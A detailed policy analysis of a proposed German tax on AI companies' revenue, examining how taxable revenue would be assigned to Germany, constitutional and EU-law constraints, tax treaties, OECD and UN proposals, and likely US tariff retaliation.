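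Such rough rules do little harm under VAT, because most business customers deduct the tax, so the choice of country rarely changes what they pay. An AI revenue tax would have no such deduction. If the French group buys accounts in Paris that its German subsidiary might otherwise buy itself, Germany would lose about €43,000 a year at a 3% rate. Few companies would rearrange their contracts to save that amount, especially since the developer owes the tax. At the 18.5% rate needed to raise €1 billion, the loss from the same contract would be about €266,000 a year.

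### What each test assigns to Germany

A data center test would count revenue as German to the extent that computers in Germany do the work. Neither VAT law nor the OECD text locates AI services in this way. In the example, the test gives Germany a quarter of the revenue. That share could change from hour to hour, because developers can send requests to whichever data center has free capacity.

The results also depend on whether Germany taxes the developer or the cloud company:

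| Test | German part of the developer's €8m | German part of the cloud company's €10m |
|---|---|---|
| Billing address of the direct customer | €0 | €10m |
| Billing address, looking through the reseller | €8m | €10m |
| IP address of the server sending the requests | €0 | €0 |
| Location of the bookkeeping program's users | €3.2m | €4m |
| Place of use under the OECD rules | €8m | €10m |
| Location of the data center | €2m | €2.5m |

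If Germany taxed both companies by the final customer's billing address, it would charge 3% on €18 million, although the Munich company paid only €10 million. Exempting sales to resellers would prevent this double counting.

Two countries can also tax the same sale if they choose different tests. If Germany taxed by billing address and France introduced an AI tax based on users' location, Germany would tax all €8 million of the developer's revenue and France would tax 30% of it, or €2.4 million. At 3% in both countries, the developer would owe €312,000 instead of €240,000. If Sweden also taxed the computing done there, the three countries would together tax €16.4 million, about twice the developer's revenue. Different tests can also leave some revenue untaxed. If Germany taxed by users' location and France by billing address, Germany would tax €3.2 million and France nothing. Amount A would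 avoid both problems because all participating countries would apply the same rules.

The billing address test also puts German exporters at a disadvantage. If the cloud company passes on the full tax, the Munich company pays €300,000 more for its AI, including €180,000 for a model that customers abroad use. A French competitor that sells similar software in Germany pays nothing extra, because its bills go to France. VAT avoids this by exempting exports and taxing imports. A test based on the final users would treat the two companies alike, but it would depend on usage data from software companies worldwide.

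### Bundles, free users and what the tax office can check

Software companies often sell AI as part of a package. The OECD text treats a package with a single price as one item, unless a main reason for the single price was to manipulate how the revenue is classified. If customers pay separately for an add-on that they would not buy without the main product, the company can divide the revenue from both among countries in the same way. The add-on must bring in no more than 15% of their combined revenue, and all such add-ons together must make up no more than 5% of the group's revenue. An AI assistant that earns €10 million alongside €90 million of office software would meet the 15% limit.

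These rules assign the revenue from a package to a country but do not determine how much of the package's price is for AI. Amount A would apply to nearly all of a company's revenue, so its drafters did not need to separate the AI revenue. A German law would need a further rule for that, such as counting a fixed share of the price as AI revenue.

The billing address test excludes free users because they receive no bills, which is reasonable for subscription revenue. Suppose a developer earns €10 billion from subscriptions worldwide, and Germany has 3% of the subscribers but 5% of all users. Assigning the revenue by share of all users would raise Germany's portion from €300 million to €500 million, and the additional €200 million would come from subscribers in other countries. Free users should be counted for advertising revenue, however, because advertisers pay to reach them. The OECD text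 assigns advertising revenue to the viewer's country and splits commissions on most online purchases equally between the buyer's country and the seller's. A German AI tax would likewise need different tests for different kinds of revenue.

German tax offices could check many billing addresses against VAT data. Companies using the EU's joint filing system report their sales to consumers by country. Companies based in the EU report how much they bill each business customer in other member states. In the example, German officials could see that the cloud company billed €10 million to Munich. They would not see the Irish subsidiary's €8 million, because that sale went to Luxembourg, and they could not tell how much of the €10 million was for AI rather than storage. A Californian developer that sells directly to German businesses files no such report. Its customers declare their purchases under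 the reverse charge, but only as a total that does not name the sellers.

Users' locations are much harder to verify because the records belong to developers and software companies. Germany could ask the Irish authorities for help under EU rules on tax cooperation, but Irish officials would have to examine server logs to enforce a German tax. Under the OECD text, location data count as reliable if the company already uses them for its business or to meet a legal duty, if a third party's records confirm them, or if two of the listed kinds of data agree. Billing addresses easily qualify because companies already need them for VAT.

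Germany would probably do best to assign AI revenue by billing address, with a rule for tracing sales through resellers to the final customer and reports on actual use from the largest customers. This is close to the OECD's approach. It would leave exporters at a disadvantage, but at a 3% rate that seems a smaller problem than basing the tax on data that officials cannot check.

### Why the data center test fits Wildberger's aim badly

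The coalition does want to use the location of data centers for another purpose, to give host towns more of the local trade tax. WTS's *TaxWeekly 21 2026* (2026) reports that its leaders agreed on the plan on 2 July 2026. Under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026), the federal income tax bill of September, companies that only run data centers would from 2027 divide the taxable amount 10% by wages and 90% by each site's contracted electrical capacity.

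A data center company might pay 5% of its wages in a small town but have 80% of its contracted capacity there, with the rest at its head office and another site. The town's share of the taxable amount would rise from 5% to 72.5% (a tenth of 5% plus nine tenths of 80%). If the company owes €2.8 million in trade tax, the town would receive about €2 million instead of €140,000. The company's total bill would change only if the municipalities charge different rates. Two digital industry associations, Bitkom (*Referentenentwurf eines EStReformG 2027*, 2026) and eco (2026), welcome the aim in principle.

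The government's reasons do not apply to a tax on AI revenue. Data centers take up land, make noise and need a lot of electricity and water, so the bill compensates the towns that put up with them. Contracted capacity is also easy to verify. But a data center's electrical capacity does not show where its AI customers are, and the people who need retraining may live hundreds of kilometers from it.

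Dividing a tax within Germany is also different from deciding whether Germany may tax a sale. Under the coalition's plan, the taxable amount stays in Germany whichever town receives it. But if a national tax depended on where the data center was, a developer could avoid the tax by moving the computing to Sweden. At a 3% rate, a developer earning €200 million a year from models running in Frankfurt would save €6 million a year by moving.

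Wildberger's ministry wants to attract data centers by making sites attractive to investors and seeking competitive electricity prices, according to the strategy it sent to the Bundestag in March (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, 2026). The government also wants data centers to strengthen Germany's digital sovereignty, meaning the country's control over the technology it depends on. A data center test would work against both goals, because a provider's revenue from a German bank would be taxable if the bank insisted on having its data processed in Germany, but not if it accepted processing in Sweden.

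A data center test fits one part of what Wildberger said, since a data center creates some of its value where it stands. But a company that runs its own data center in Germany generally has a permanent establishment there, so Germany can already tax the profit from it. Wildberger complained about developers that serve German customers entirely from abroad, and they would owe nothing under this test. A developer that served French customers from Frankfurt would owe German tax on those sales.

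## German constitutional law, EU law and tax treaties

A German AI revenue tax would have to comply with the German constitution, EU law and Germany's tax treaties. The constitution is the strictest of the three. It limits which taxes the federation may introduce, and it would probably rule out a special levy that made AI companies pay for retraining the general workforce. EU law allows revenue taxes with high thresholds even when mostly foreign companies pay them, but it restricts some details of their design. The tax treaties probably do not restrict such a tax unless it too closely resembles a tax on profit.

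### The nuclear fuel tax ruling

From 2011 to 2016, Germany taxed the fuel that power companies used in their nuclear reactors. The law classified this as a consumption tax, a type whose revenue generally belongs to the federation alone. One operator paid about €96 million in 2011 and sued. The finance court in Hamburg referred the case to the Federal Constitutional Court (2017), which declared the law void on 13 April 2017.

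The constitution lists types of tax and assigns the revenue from each to the federation, the states, the municipalities or several of them. The court held that neither the federation nor the states may invent a tax outside this list, because it would then be unclear who owned the revenue and people would face an unpredictable variety of taxes. The nuclear fuel tax did not qualify as a consumption tax because consumption taxes are aimed at private spending, and reactor fuel is purely a means of production.

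The ruling applied retroactively, so the state had to refund a tax that had raised €6.285 billion. In 2022 the court decided that the state did not have to add interest, in the case of a company that had paid €54.7 million in 2016 and got it back a year later, according to the court's press release *Constitutional complaint seeking payment of interest on unduly paid nuclear fuel tax* (2022). If the court struck down an AI tax in the same way after five years, and the tax had raised €162 million a year (the middle estimate for a 3% rate), the state would have to refund about €810 million.

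Two of the judges, Peter Huber and Peter Müller, thought the federation could introduce new kinds of tax if the Bundesrat consented. They still considered the nuclear fuel tax void because the Bundesrat had not consented. Their approach would make an AI tax much easier to defend, but it was a minority opinion.

Under the majority's rule, the Bundestag can still create a new tax within one of the listed types. The Bundestag's research service explains in *Abgabe für Online-Plattformen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), a paper on the planned platform levy, that these types are broad categories. To decide whether a tax fits a type, courts look at who owes it, what it applies to, how the law measures it and how the state collects it. The main question is whether the new tax draws on the same source of economic capacity as a tax on the list.

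### Which type an AI tax could belong to

The main candidates differ in who would receive the money, as the research service's *Steuerkompetenzen von Bund und Ländern* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2022) shows:

| Type of tax | Who receives the revenue | Fit with an AI revenue tax |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover tax | Federation, states and municipalities | Probably the best |
| Transaction tax | Mostly the states | Possible |
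| Consumption tax | Mostly the federation | Poor if businesses are customers |
| Corporation tax | Federation and states, half each | Poor, because the tax ignores profit |
| Supplement to corporation tax | Federation | Only as a different kind of tax |

The German constitution has used the term "turnover tax", which now covers VAT, since 1949. German turnover tax was then charged on gross sales, with no deduction for tax paid at earlier stages, so the term can hardly be limited to modern VAT. An opponent could still argue that Wildberger's tax falls outside it, because customers are meant to bear a turnover tax and he wanted the companies that profit from AI to pay.

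Designing the AI tax as a consumption tax would be legally risky after the 2017 ruling. Consumption taxes cover everyday goods that people soon use up, and the seller normally passes the tax on to the final consumer. AI access is a service, and businesses buy about half or more of what OpenAI sells. A law firm's AI subscription is a means of production, much like the reactor fuel in the 2017 case. But Germany charges its electricity tax, which is a consumption tax, on many businesses, so business use alone may not rule out a consumption tax on AI. Limiting the tax to private subscriptions would reduce the risk, but would also leave much of the revenue untaxed.

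Transaction taxes attach to legal dealings, such as buying land or placing a bet. In 2021 Germany introduced one, a 5.3% tax on stakes in online slot machine games. An operator challenged the federation's power to levy it and lost in November 2025. The ruling is encouraging for a tax on AI sales, which are also dealings between a provider and a customer. But the revenue would go to the states, not to the Federal Employment Agency, which pays for much of Germany's retraining. The federation would also have to show that a uniform national law was necessary.

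The federation would have to share the revenue from a turnover tax. Under the basic percentages set for VAT in 2020, before fixed adjustments, the federation receives about 53%, the states 45% and the municipalities 2%. At those percentages, the federation would get about €86 million of €162 million. The Bundestag could choose a different split, but the Bundesrat would have to agree to any tax whose revenue went even partly to the states or municipalities.

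The federation could add a supplement to corporation tax without the Bundesrat's consent and keep all the revenue. The existing solidarity surcharge is such a supplement, at 5.5% of the tax owed. The Constitutional Court requires an additional financial need connected with a particular federal task, and a large retraining program might qualify. The supplement would have to end or change once that need had clearly disappeared. It would also have to stay small relative to the main tax, and legal scholars have proposed limits ranging from 5.5% to 10%.

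Corporation tax yields roughly €40 billion a year, so a further 2.5% supplement would raise about €1 billion, several times as much as a 3% AI tax. That would bring the total supplement to 8%, a level whose legality scholars dispute. The supplement is the safest way for the federation to fund retraining, but it would miss the companies Wildberger complained about, because a Californian developer that owes no German corporation tax would owe no supplement.

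The Bundestag would also have to treat similar taxpayers alike, whatever type of tax it chose. It has wide freedom to decide what to tax, so taxing AI but not other software is probably defensible. A definition of AI that covered one accounting program but not a nearly identical one would be harder to justify.

### Reserving tax revenue for retraining

German budget law normally pools all tax revenue to pay for all spending. This lets parliament change its priorities each year and keeps a program's budget from rising and falling with a single tax. If AI revenue doubled while unemployment fell, an earmarked fund might have more money than it could usefully spend, and in a downturn it might have too little.

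Earmarking is legal, however. *Abgabe für Online-Plattformen* explains that a law or the budget may reserve tax revenue for a purpose, and that the charge remains a tax. The Constitutional Court accepted this when Germany reserved money from its electricity and fuel taxes for pensions. It would object only if earmarking reserved an indefensible share of the state's revenue. €162 million is about 0.02% of what Germany collects in taxes.

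Earmarking may not increase spending on retraining, which is its main weakness. If the government now spends €500 million of ordinary tax money on a retraining program and adds €86 million from an AI tax, it can cut the ordinary money to €414 million. The program would then be no bigger, even though all the AI tax revenue went to retraining. A law could require the new money to come on top of existing spending, but later governments could change that law.

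### Why a special levy would struggle

A special levy would keep the money outside the ordinary budget and away from the states. In exchange, it has to pass a much stricter test, which the Constitutional Court set out in *Urteil vom 10. Dezember 1980* (BVerfG, 1980), a ruling on a levy for vocational training. The court wanted special levies to be a rare exception and required the following:

- The people or companies charged must form a group with common interests or circumstances that already set it apart from everyone else.
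- The group must be clearly closer to the purpose of the levy than any other group or taxpayers in general, and so have a special responsibility for it.
- The state must use the money in the group's interest.
- If the levy continues for a long time, the legislature must keep checking whether it is still justified.

The law behind the case dated from 1976, when there were too few training places for the large number of school leavers. If places were scarce, the government could charge employers up to 0.25% of their wage bill above DM 400,000 and give the money to companies that trained more apprentices. A company with a wage bill of DM 10 million would have paid at most DM 24,000. Nearly 90% of employers would have paid nothing because of the DM 400,000 allowance.

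The court considered the levy itself permissible because employers were a distinct group that had traditionally been responsible for practical training and needed skilled workers. Bavaria, which had challenged the law, still won because the Bundesrat had not agreed to the law's rules on administrative procedure, such as the authorities' right to inspect company books.

Wildberger's retraining plan would be much harder to justify as a levy on AI companies. Developers of general-purpose models might count as a distinct group, since the EU's AI Act already treats them as one. They could also bear some responsibility, as polluters can owe a levy for the costs they cause, but the employer decides whether to replace a clerk with software. People also need retraining because of trade, new energy technology and the decline of particular industries, so retraining looks like something taxpayers in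 general should fund.

The biggest obstacle is the requirement that a levy benefit the group that pays it. Wildberger spoke of retraining people for fields such as the skilled trades and care. If a levy on OpenAI pays for a former programmer to become a nurse, the nurse and the hospital benefit, but OpenAI gains almost nothing. The court has relaxed this requirement over time, so an indirect benefit can be enough. Teaching office workers to use AI might qualify, because it could bring AI companies more customers. A levy limited to such training would exclude much of what Wildberger had in mind. Weimer's platform levy has a similar problem, since the media would benefit from money paid by the platforms.

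In *Zur Verfassungsmäßigkeit einer sog. Ausbildungsumlage* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2016), the research service examined a plan to charge every business 2% of its wage bill and spend part of the money on state-run training outside companies. Employers would gain from the additional skilled workers, but the service doubted that this was enough to justify the charge, because the state could just as well pay for such training from taxes.

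A levy on all employers that reimbursed companies for retraining their own staff would be closer to the version the court accepted in 1980. In December 2024, Bremen's constitutional court, the Staatsgerichtshof, upheld the state's training fund, to which employers contribute. However, the legal opinion *Rechtsgutachten Ausbildungsplatzumlage Berlin*, published by the German start-up association, argues that Berlin's training levy is unconstitutional as drafted.

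Gross wages in Germany total roughly €2 trillion a year, so an employer levy of 0.1% would raise about €2 billion, around 12 times the middle estimate for the AI tax. But the levy would charge a company more for keeping its clerks than for replacing them, and a foreign developer with no staff in Germany would pay nothing.

### Why EU law would probably not treat it as a second VAT

Article 401 of the VAT Directive prohibits national taxes that work like VAT. The EU's Court of Justice compares a disputed tax with VAT's four essential features. VAT applies to transactions generally, is proportional to the price, is due at every stage of production and distribution, and lets each business deduct the tax paid at earlier stages.

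In March 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test to a Hungarian tax on telecommunications revenue. According to *The special taxes levied in Hungary on the turnover of telecommunications operators* (2020), the tax was neither due at each stage nor deductible, so Article 401 did not prohibit it. A simple 3% tax on large AI developers' revenue would be allowed for the same reasons.

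The test matters more for the version in which every company in the chain pays the tax but deducts the AI services it buys. That version avoids taxing the same service several times, but it has three of VAT's four features. It would probably still pass the test because it would cover only AI. If Germany extended it to all software, or even all digital services, the difference from VAT would shrink.

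German lawyers might have to argue before the Constitutional Court that the AI tax is a turnover tax, and before the Court of Justice that it does not work like one. Both arguments can be true, because the German category of turnover taxes includes more than VAT.

### Thresholds that mostly affect foreign companies

Vodafone's and Tesco's Hungarian subsidiaries objected to Hungary's taxes on telecommunications and retail revenue. The rates rose with a company's revenue, steeply in retail, and the lowest band was tax-free. In the years at issue, the companies that stayed within the tax-free band all had Hungarian owners, while most of those in the higher bands had owners from other EU countries. The subsidiaries argued that this was discriminatory.

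The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that member states may tax revenue at progressive rates because revenue is a neutral measure and gives some indication of a company's ability to pay. Foreign-owned companies paid most of the tax because they had the highest sales in Hungary. The tax-free band applied to every company, so even the largest paid nothing on the first part of its revenue.

The rulings help the case for a German AI tax, which would also fall mainly on foreign companies because they sell the most. But a typical digital services tax differs from the Hungarian taxes. Its domestic threshold is usually a trigger, above which all domestic revenue is taxed, rather than a tax-free allowance. With a threshold of €25 million and a 3% rate, a developer with €200 million in German AI revenue would owe €6 million under a trigger and €5.25 million under an allowance like the British one.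 An allowance would follow the Court's reasoning more closely and would cost little revenue.

The worldwide threshold is a greater risk. Suppose an independent German company and the Irish subsidiary of a global group each earn €100 million from AI in Germany. With a worldwide threshold of €750 million, the Irish subsidiary would owe €3 million and the German company nothing. In 2014, in a case brought by the sports retailer Hervis, the Court objected to another part of the same Hungarian retail tax, a rule that added up the revenue of linked companies before applying steeply rising rates. It found that the rule discriminated indirectly if the groups in the top band were mostly foreign. Germany could answer that a worldwide threshold exempts smaller groups from every country and reflects a group's ability to pay. That defense is reasonable, but the Vodafone and Tesco rulings do not settle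 whether it would succeed.

These freedoms protect companies established in the EU. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary could rely on the freedom to provide services, but a company selling directly from California could not. Germany should therefore avoid taxing only foreign suppliers or exempting companies that already pay German profit tax. Such an exemption would fit Wildberger's complaint, but it would free a Munich company from the revenue tax while a competitor in Dublin or Paris paid it on the same service.

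EU law also limits how Germany could enforce the tax. WTS Global's *The ECJ rules in favour of Hungarian progressive turnover taxes* (2020) covers a third decision from the same day, about Hungary's tax on advertising revenue. Hungary had fined Google's Irish company about €3 million within days for failing to register. The Court accepted the duty to register but rejected the fines, because companies already registered in Hungary faced far lower ones. Germany could therefore require foreign AI companies to register, but its penalties would have to be in line with those for domestic companies.

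### State aid and the cost of earmarking

EU state aid rules restrict selective advantages for particular companies, including some tax exemptions. The European Commission used these rules against a Polish retail tax and the Hungarian advertising tax, arguing that the lower rates for smaller companies were illegal aid.

Poland's tax took effect in September 2016. It exempted the first 17 million złotys (about €4 million) of monthly revenue and taxed revenue above that at 0.8% up to 170 million złotys and at 1.4% beyond it. A retailer with monthly sales of 200 million złotys would have owed about 1.6 million, or 0.8% of its revenue, while one with 15 million would have owed nothing. Hungary's tax had six rates at first and later two.

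The Commission lost in the EU's General Court in 2019 and again on appeal. In *The Polish tax on the retail sector and the Hungarian tax* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2021), the higher court explains that member states may design taxes as they see fit where the EU has not harmonized the law. Progressive rates are part of a country's normal tax system unless the tax is manifestly discriminatory in design. The Commission had not shown that either tax was.

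A high threshold in a German AI tax would therefore probably not count as state aid. Exempting Mistral and Black Forest Labs because they are European would be much harder to defend. A €2 billion threshold could have a similar effect, but statements that ministers had chosen the figure to spare European companies would help anyone challenging it.

Relief for loss-making companies also looks possible. When Hungary's advertising tax began, companies with no profit in 2013 could deduct half of certain past losses. The Court accepted this as an objective distinction because such companies had less ability to pay. Germany could use that argument for an option like the British one for low-margin groups.

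Earmarking the AI tax's revenue could bring the tax under EU state aid rules, which normally do not affect a tax that pays into the general budget. In the Vodafone and Tesco cases, the Court explained that a tax can become part of an aid measure if the law reserves its revenue for that aid. If Germany reserved the revenue for subsidies to selected employers, an illegal subsidy could endanger the tax. Funding courses open to all unemployed people, or training aid that meets existing EU rules, would carry less risk.

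### What the treaties with the United States and Ireland cover

Most of the large AI developers are American, and some sell to Europeans through Irish companies, so Germany's treaties with the United States and Ireland matter most. The American treaty dates from 1989 and the present Irish one from 2011. On the German side, both cover income tax, corporation tax, trade tax and capital tax, along with similar taxes introduced later. Neither lists VAT.

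If the AI tax fell under these treaties, the permanent establishment rule in their article on business profits would largely defeat the tax's purpose. Even when an American or Irish company has a permanent establishment in Germany, Germany may tax only the profit attributable to that establishment.

The article on royalties would not help either, because both treaties generally let only the country where the recipient is based tax payments for the use of rights such as copyrights and patents. Even if a contract for an AI model gives a German company enough rights to trigger German withholding tax, Germany would normally have to exempt the payment or refund the tax.

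Whether the treaties cover the charge depends on its substance, so calling it a tax on services would not be enough to escape them. A revenue tax arguably falls outside them because it applies to sales, ignores costs and is due even from a company that loses money. In that respect it resembles VAT or an insurance tax more than corporation tax. American rules give this view some support, since the US Treasury does not let companies credit digital services taxes against their US income tax, although it allows this for many foreign income taxes.

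The opposing argument is that a tax on gross amounts can still be an income tax. Treaties already treat withholding taxes on dividends, interest and royalties as income taxes, although the payer deducts nothing for the recipient's costs. The Irish treaty, like the OECD's model, covers taxes on "elements of income", a phrase that a court could read broadly. Critics also point out that governments have often defended digital taxes as a substitute for taxing profits they cannot reach. They could quote Wildberger's demand that value created in Germany should also be taxed there.

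The argument that the tax falls outside the tax treaties seems stronger for a plain 3% tax on AI sales, and weaker the more the tax depends on profit. An option for companies with low margins would make the tax fairer to young developers and probably acceptable under EU law, but it would also make the tax look more like an income tax. So would letting companies subtract the AI tax from their German corporation tax bill. The Bundestag may therefore have to choose between a tax that takes account of losses and one that is clearly outside the treaties.

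The treaties' ban on discrimination is a smaller obstacle. In Germany's treaty with the United States, the ban applies to taxes of every kind, so it could cover an AI tax that the other articles do not. It prevents Germany from treating an American-owned German subsidiary worse than a similar company because of its ownership. A revenue threshold does not refer to ownership, and under the OECD's commentary such clauses should not be extended to indirect discrimination. The treaty ban is therefore narrower than the EU rules at issue in the Hungarian cases.

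A conflict with a tax treaty might not stop the tax in German courts. In December 2015 the Constitutional Court held that the Bundestag may pass a law that departs from an earlier tax treaty. Companies would then have to pay, although Germany would be breaching the treaty. The other country's government could complain, end the treaty or retaliate.

### How Amount A would work

Amount A, the stalled OECD plan for sharing out taxing rights, would be an exception to the permanent establishment rule. It would apply to groups with more than €20 billion in worldwide revenue and a profit margin above 10%, though industries such as mining and regulated banking would be exempt. The countries where a group's customers are could tax a quarter of its profit above that margin, divided among them in proportion to its sales in each.

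Suppose a group has €50 billion in revenue and €15 billion in profit, and makes 5% of its sales in Germany. The first €5 billion of profit stays under the old rules. Of the remaining €10 billion, a quarter, or €2.5 billion, is taxable in the customers' countries. Germany's share is €125 million, and a 30% tax on it raises €37.5 million. An adjustment for profit that Germany already taxes could reduce that revenue. A 3% tax on all the group's German revenue would raise €75 million.

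What Germany would receive from an AI company under Amount A depends heavily on the company's profit. OpenAI meets the revenue threshold, but Germany would receive nothing from it while it makes losses. A profitable group such as Alphabet or Microsoft could be covered, and tax offices would not have to work out how much of its revenue came from AI.

In return, countries would have to give up their digital services taxes. *Digitalsteuern in der Europäischen Union* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2022) traces this condition to the OECD statement of July 2021. The OECD's October 2023 draft treaty lists existing taxes to be removed, including those in France and Austria.

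The Amount A convention also has a test for new taxes. It applies to any tax that depends mainly on where customers or users are, that falls in practice on foreign companies, and that the country treats as outside its income tax treaties. A country that kept such a tax would lose its share of Amount A. A German AI tax would probably meet all three conditions, and its legal defense depends on the third. Germany could keep the tax for now, but if Amount A ever took effect, it would have to choose between the tax and its share.

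### Why Amount A has not taken effect

The draft treaty can enter into force only if at least 30 countries that together hold 600 of 999 points ratify it. The points reflect where the largest corporate groups have their headquarters. The United States has 486 points and all other countries together have 513, so the treaty cannot enter into force without the United States. American ratification would normally need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States. Brazil, Colombia and India had also objected to parts of the draft.

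The OECD talks made more progress on the other half of the deal, a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits. In January 2026, participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the tax's main international rules. The agreement did not revive Amount A. The minimum tax would do little to achieve Wildberger's aim, because it sets a minimum level of tax on companies' worldwide profits and gives Germany no general right to tax sales to German customers.

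Since 2021 the United Nations model tax treaty has contained an optional article on automated digital services, which lets the customer's country tax payments for them even if the provider has no office there. The UN's commentary suggests a modest rate of 3% or 4%. A chatbot subscription would fit the article's description of a service delivered online with little human involvement. But the article applies only if two countries include it in their treaty, and Germany's treaties with the United States and Ireland do not contain it.

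UN members were also negotiating a broader tax convention in 2026, with a separate protocol on income from cross-border services. They are due to send the texts to the General Assembly in 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and the protocol would bind only countries that ratify it. Even if adopted, the protocol would therefore leave the German–American tax treaty unchanged unless the United States joined the protocol or agreed to amend the treaty.

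## How the United States responds to digital taxes

A German AI tax that satisfied the courts could still lead to American tariffs on German exports. The United States has threatened tariffs over digital taxes since 2019, although it does not appear to have collected any by early December 2026. Even so, the threats led Canada to give up its tax in 2025 and the European Commission to drop plans for one.

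### How Section 301 works

The main legal tool is Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974. Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, explain that it permits tariffs and other sanctions against countries with "unjustifiable," "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" trade practices. Congress doesn't have to vote. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the government's trade office, takes each case through three steps:

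1. It opens an investigation, either after a complaint from a company or on its own initiative. It asks the foreign government for talks, collects written comments and usually holds a hearing.
2. It decides, normally within a year, whether the foreign measure is unfair and burdens US commerce.
3. It proposes tariffs on certain goods, collects comments again and sets the final rate. It can then delay the tariffs by up to 180 days, which gives both sides time to negotiate.

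A 2026 case about excess industrial capacity shows how long a Section 301 case takes. USTR opened it against the EU and 15 other economies on 11 March, with comments due by 15 April and hearings in early May, according to EY's *US Trade Representative initiates Section 301 investigations into structural excess capacity* (2026). USTR announced its findings on 25 November and set a hearing on the proposed tariffs for 25 January 2027. Although the government was keen to finish the case, no one would pay the tariffs until more than ten months after it opened.

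Because US law counts services as commerce, the United States can respond to a tax on software with tariffs on unrelated goods such as wine or cars. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant interviewed by 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, considers this the most damaging feature of Section 301, because exporters with no connection to technology can end up paying.

### The cases from 2019 to 2021

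The US Trade Representative opened an investigation of the French digital tax on 10 July 2019, a day before the French parliament passed it. In December it found the tax discriminatory and unreasonable. It objected that the thresholds and the choice of services singled out American companies, that the tax applied retroactively, and that it fell on revenue instead of profit. French politicians had helped the American case by calling it the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon.

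The United States first proposed tariffs of up to 100% on French goods worth $2.4 billion, including champagne and cheese. In July 2020 it settled on 25% on $1.3 billion of goods such as handbags and cosmetics, and suspended the tariffs at once. They would have cost about $325 million a year, roughly what the French tax then raised.

In June 2020 USTR opened cases against the EU and nine countries. It made findings against six of them in January 2021, the last month of Trump's first term. President Joe Biden's administration announced the tariffs that June and also suspended them immediately:

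| Country | Goods covered | Annual cost of a 25% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $887m | $222m |
| Italy | $386m | $97m |
| Spain | $324m | $81m |
| Türkiye | $310m | $78m |
| India | $119m | $30m |
| Austria | $65m | $16m |

USTR set the tariffs to raise roughly as much as each tax was expected to take from American companies. Austria's tax was small, so it faced only $16 million in tariffs, which would have given the government little reason to repeal the tax.

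On 21 October 2021 Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom reached a truce with the United States. The five countries could keep their taxes until the OECD's Amount A took effect. In some cases companies could later credit part of what they had paid against their tax under Amount A. In return, the United States dropped the suspended tariffs. Türkiye and India made similar agreements the following month. The truce was due to end in December 2023, but the governments extended it to 30 June 2024. Amount A had not taken effect when the truce expired, and the taxes remained in place.

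### American pressure in 2025

On 21 February 2025, a month into his second term, President Trump signed a memorandum telling USTR to consider reopening the cases against France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. He also asked officials to look for other countries whose taxes discriminated against American companies.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill with a different kind of retaliation, a new Section 899 that would have raised US taxes on investors and companies from countries with digital services taxes or certain other taxes. Rates would have risen by 5 percentage points a year, up to 20 points above the normal US rate. For example, a German shareholder with $1 million in American dividends usually pays $150,000 in US withholding tax under the two countries' treaty. Section 899 would have raised that to $200,000 in the first year, and the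 rate could eventually have reached 50%.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Congress to remove Section 899 on 26 June 2025, and Trump signed the tax law without it on 4 July. The Group of Seven large, rich economies had agreed to exempt American companies from parts of the international minimum tax. The deal did not settle the dispute over digital taxes, and leading Republicans said they could bring Section 899 back.

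Canada gave way in the same week. Its first digital tax payment was due on 30 June and covered revenue back to 2022, so American companies faced a bill of about $2 billion. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced it would withdraw the tax. The talks resumed, but on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%. The United Kingdom, by contrast, kept its tax when it made a trade deal with Trump in May 2025. According to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*, the British tax raises about £800 million a year.

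The EU threatened a digital levy and then dropped the idea. In April 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU had a wide range of countermeasures if tariff talks failed, and Fortune (2025) reported that these included levies on large technology companies. By July the Commission had removed a digital tax from its list of possible revenue sources for the next EU budget. Heise's *Success for Trump* describes the removal as an apparent signal to Washington in the last phase of the trade talks.

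The resulting EU–US joint statement of 21 August 2025 capped American tariffs on most EU goods, including cars, at 15%. Both sides committed "to address unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase they did not define. The EU promised not to introduce network usage fees, which would make large websites pay telecom companies for their traffic, and both sides ruled out customs duties on electronic transmissions. The EU did not agree to give up digital services taxes, but the United States could argue that these taxes are unjustified barriers. Four days later, Trump threatened substantial new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory.

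On 16 December 2025 USTR accused the EU and some of its member states of discriminating against American service companies through taxes, fines and regulation. It warned that it could respond with fees or restrictions on European services, and named companies that do well in the American market, including SAP, Siemens and DHL from Germany and Mistral from France.

### What the president can still do

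On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs. This ended Trump's broadest tariffs and removed his fastest way to carry out a tariff threat. Hours later he ordered a 10% worldwide tariff under another law, which limits such tariffs to 150 days. In July, as that tariff was about to expire, the government replaced it with Section 301 tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on dozens of economies, which it accused of doing too little to keep out goods made with forced labor.

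| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 301 | Tariffs of any height, or restrictions on services | Investigation and finding first |
| Section 232 | Tariffs on products whose import threatens national security, including cars and steel | Concerns the product, not the foreign country's tax policy |
| Section 122 | Tariffs of up to 15% to deal with balance-of-payments problems | 150 days unless Congress extends them |
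| Section 338 | Tariffs of up to 50% on countries that discriminate against US commerce | Unused from 1930 to 2025, so largely untested in court |

Trump returned to digital taxes on 15 June 2026, when he threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France repealed its tax. On 26 June he extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposed such a tax on American companies. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) quotes him as saying that the tariff would "supersede Trade Deals" and apply immediately if countries went ahead. The EU, which had ratified its own trade deal only a day earlier (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026), did not give way.

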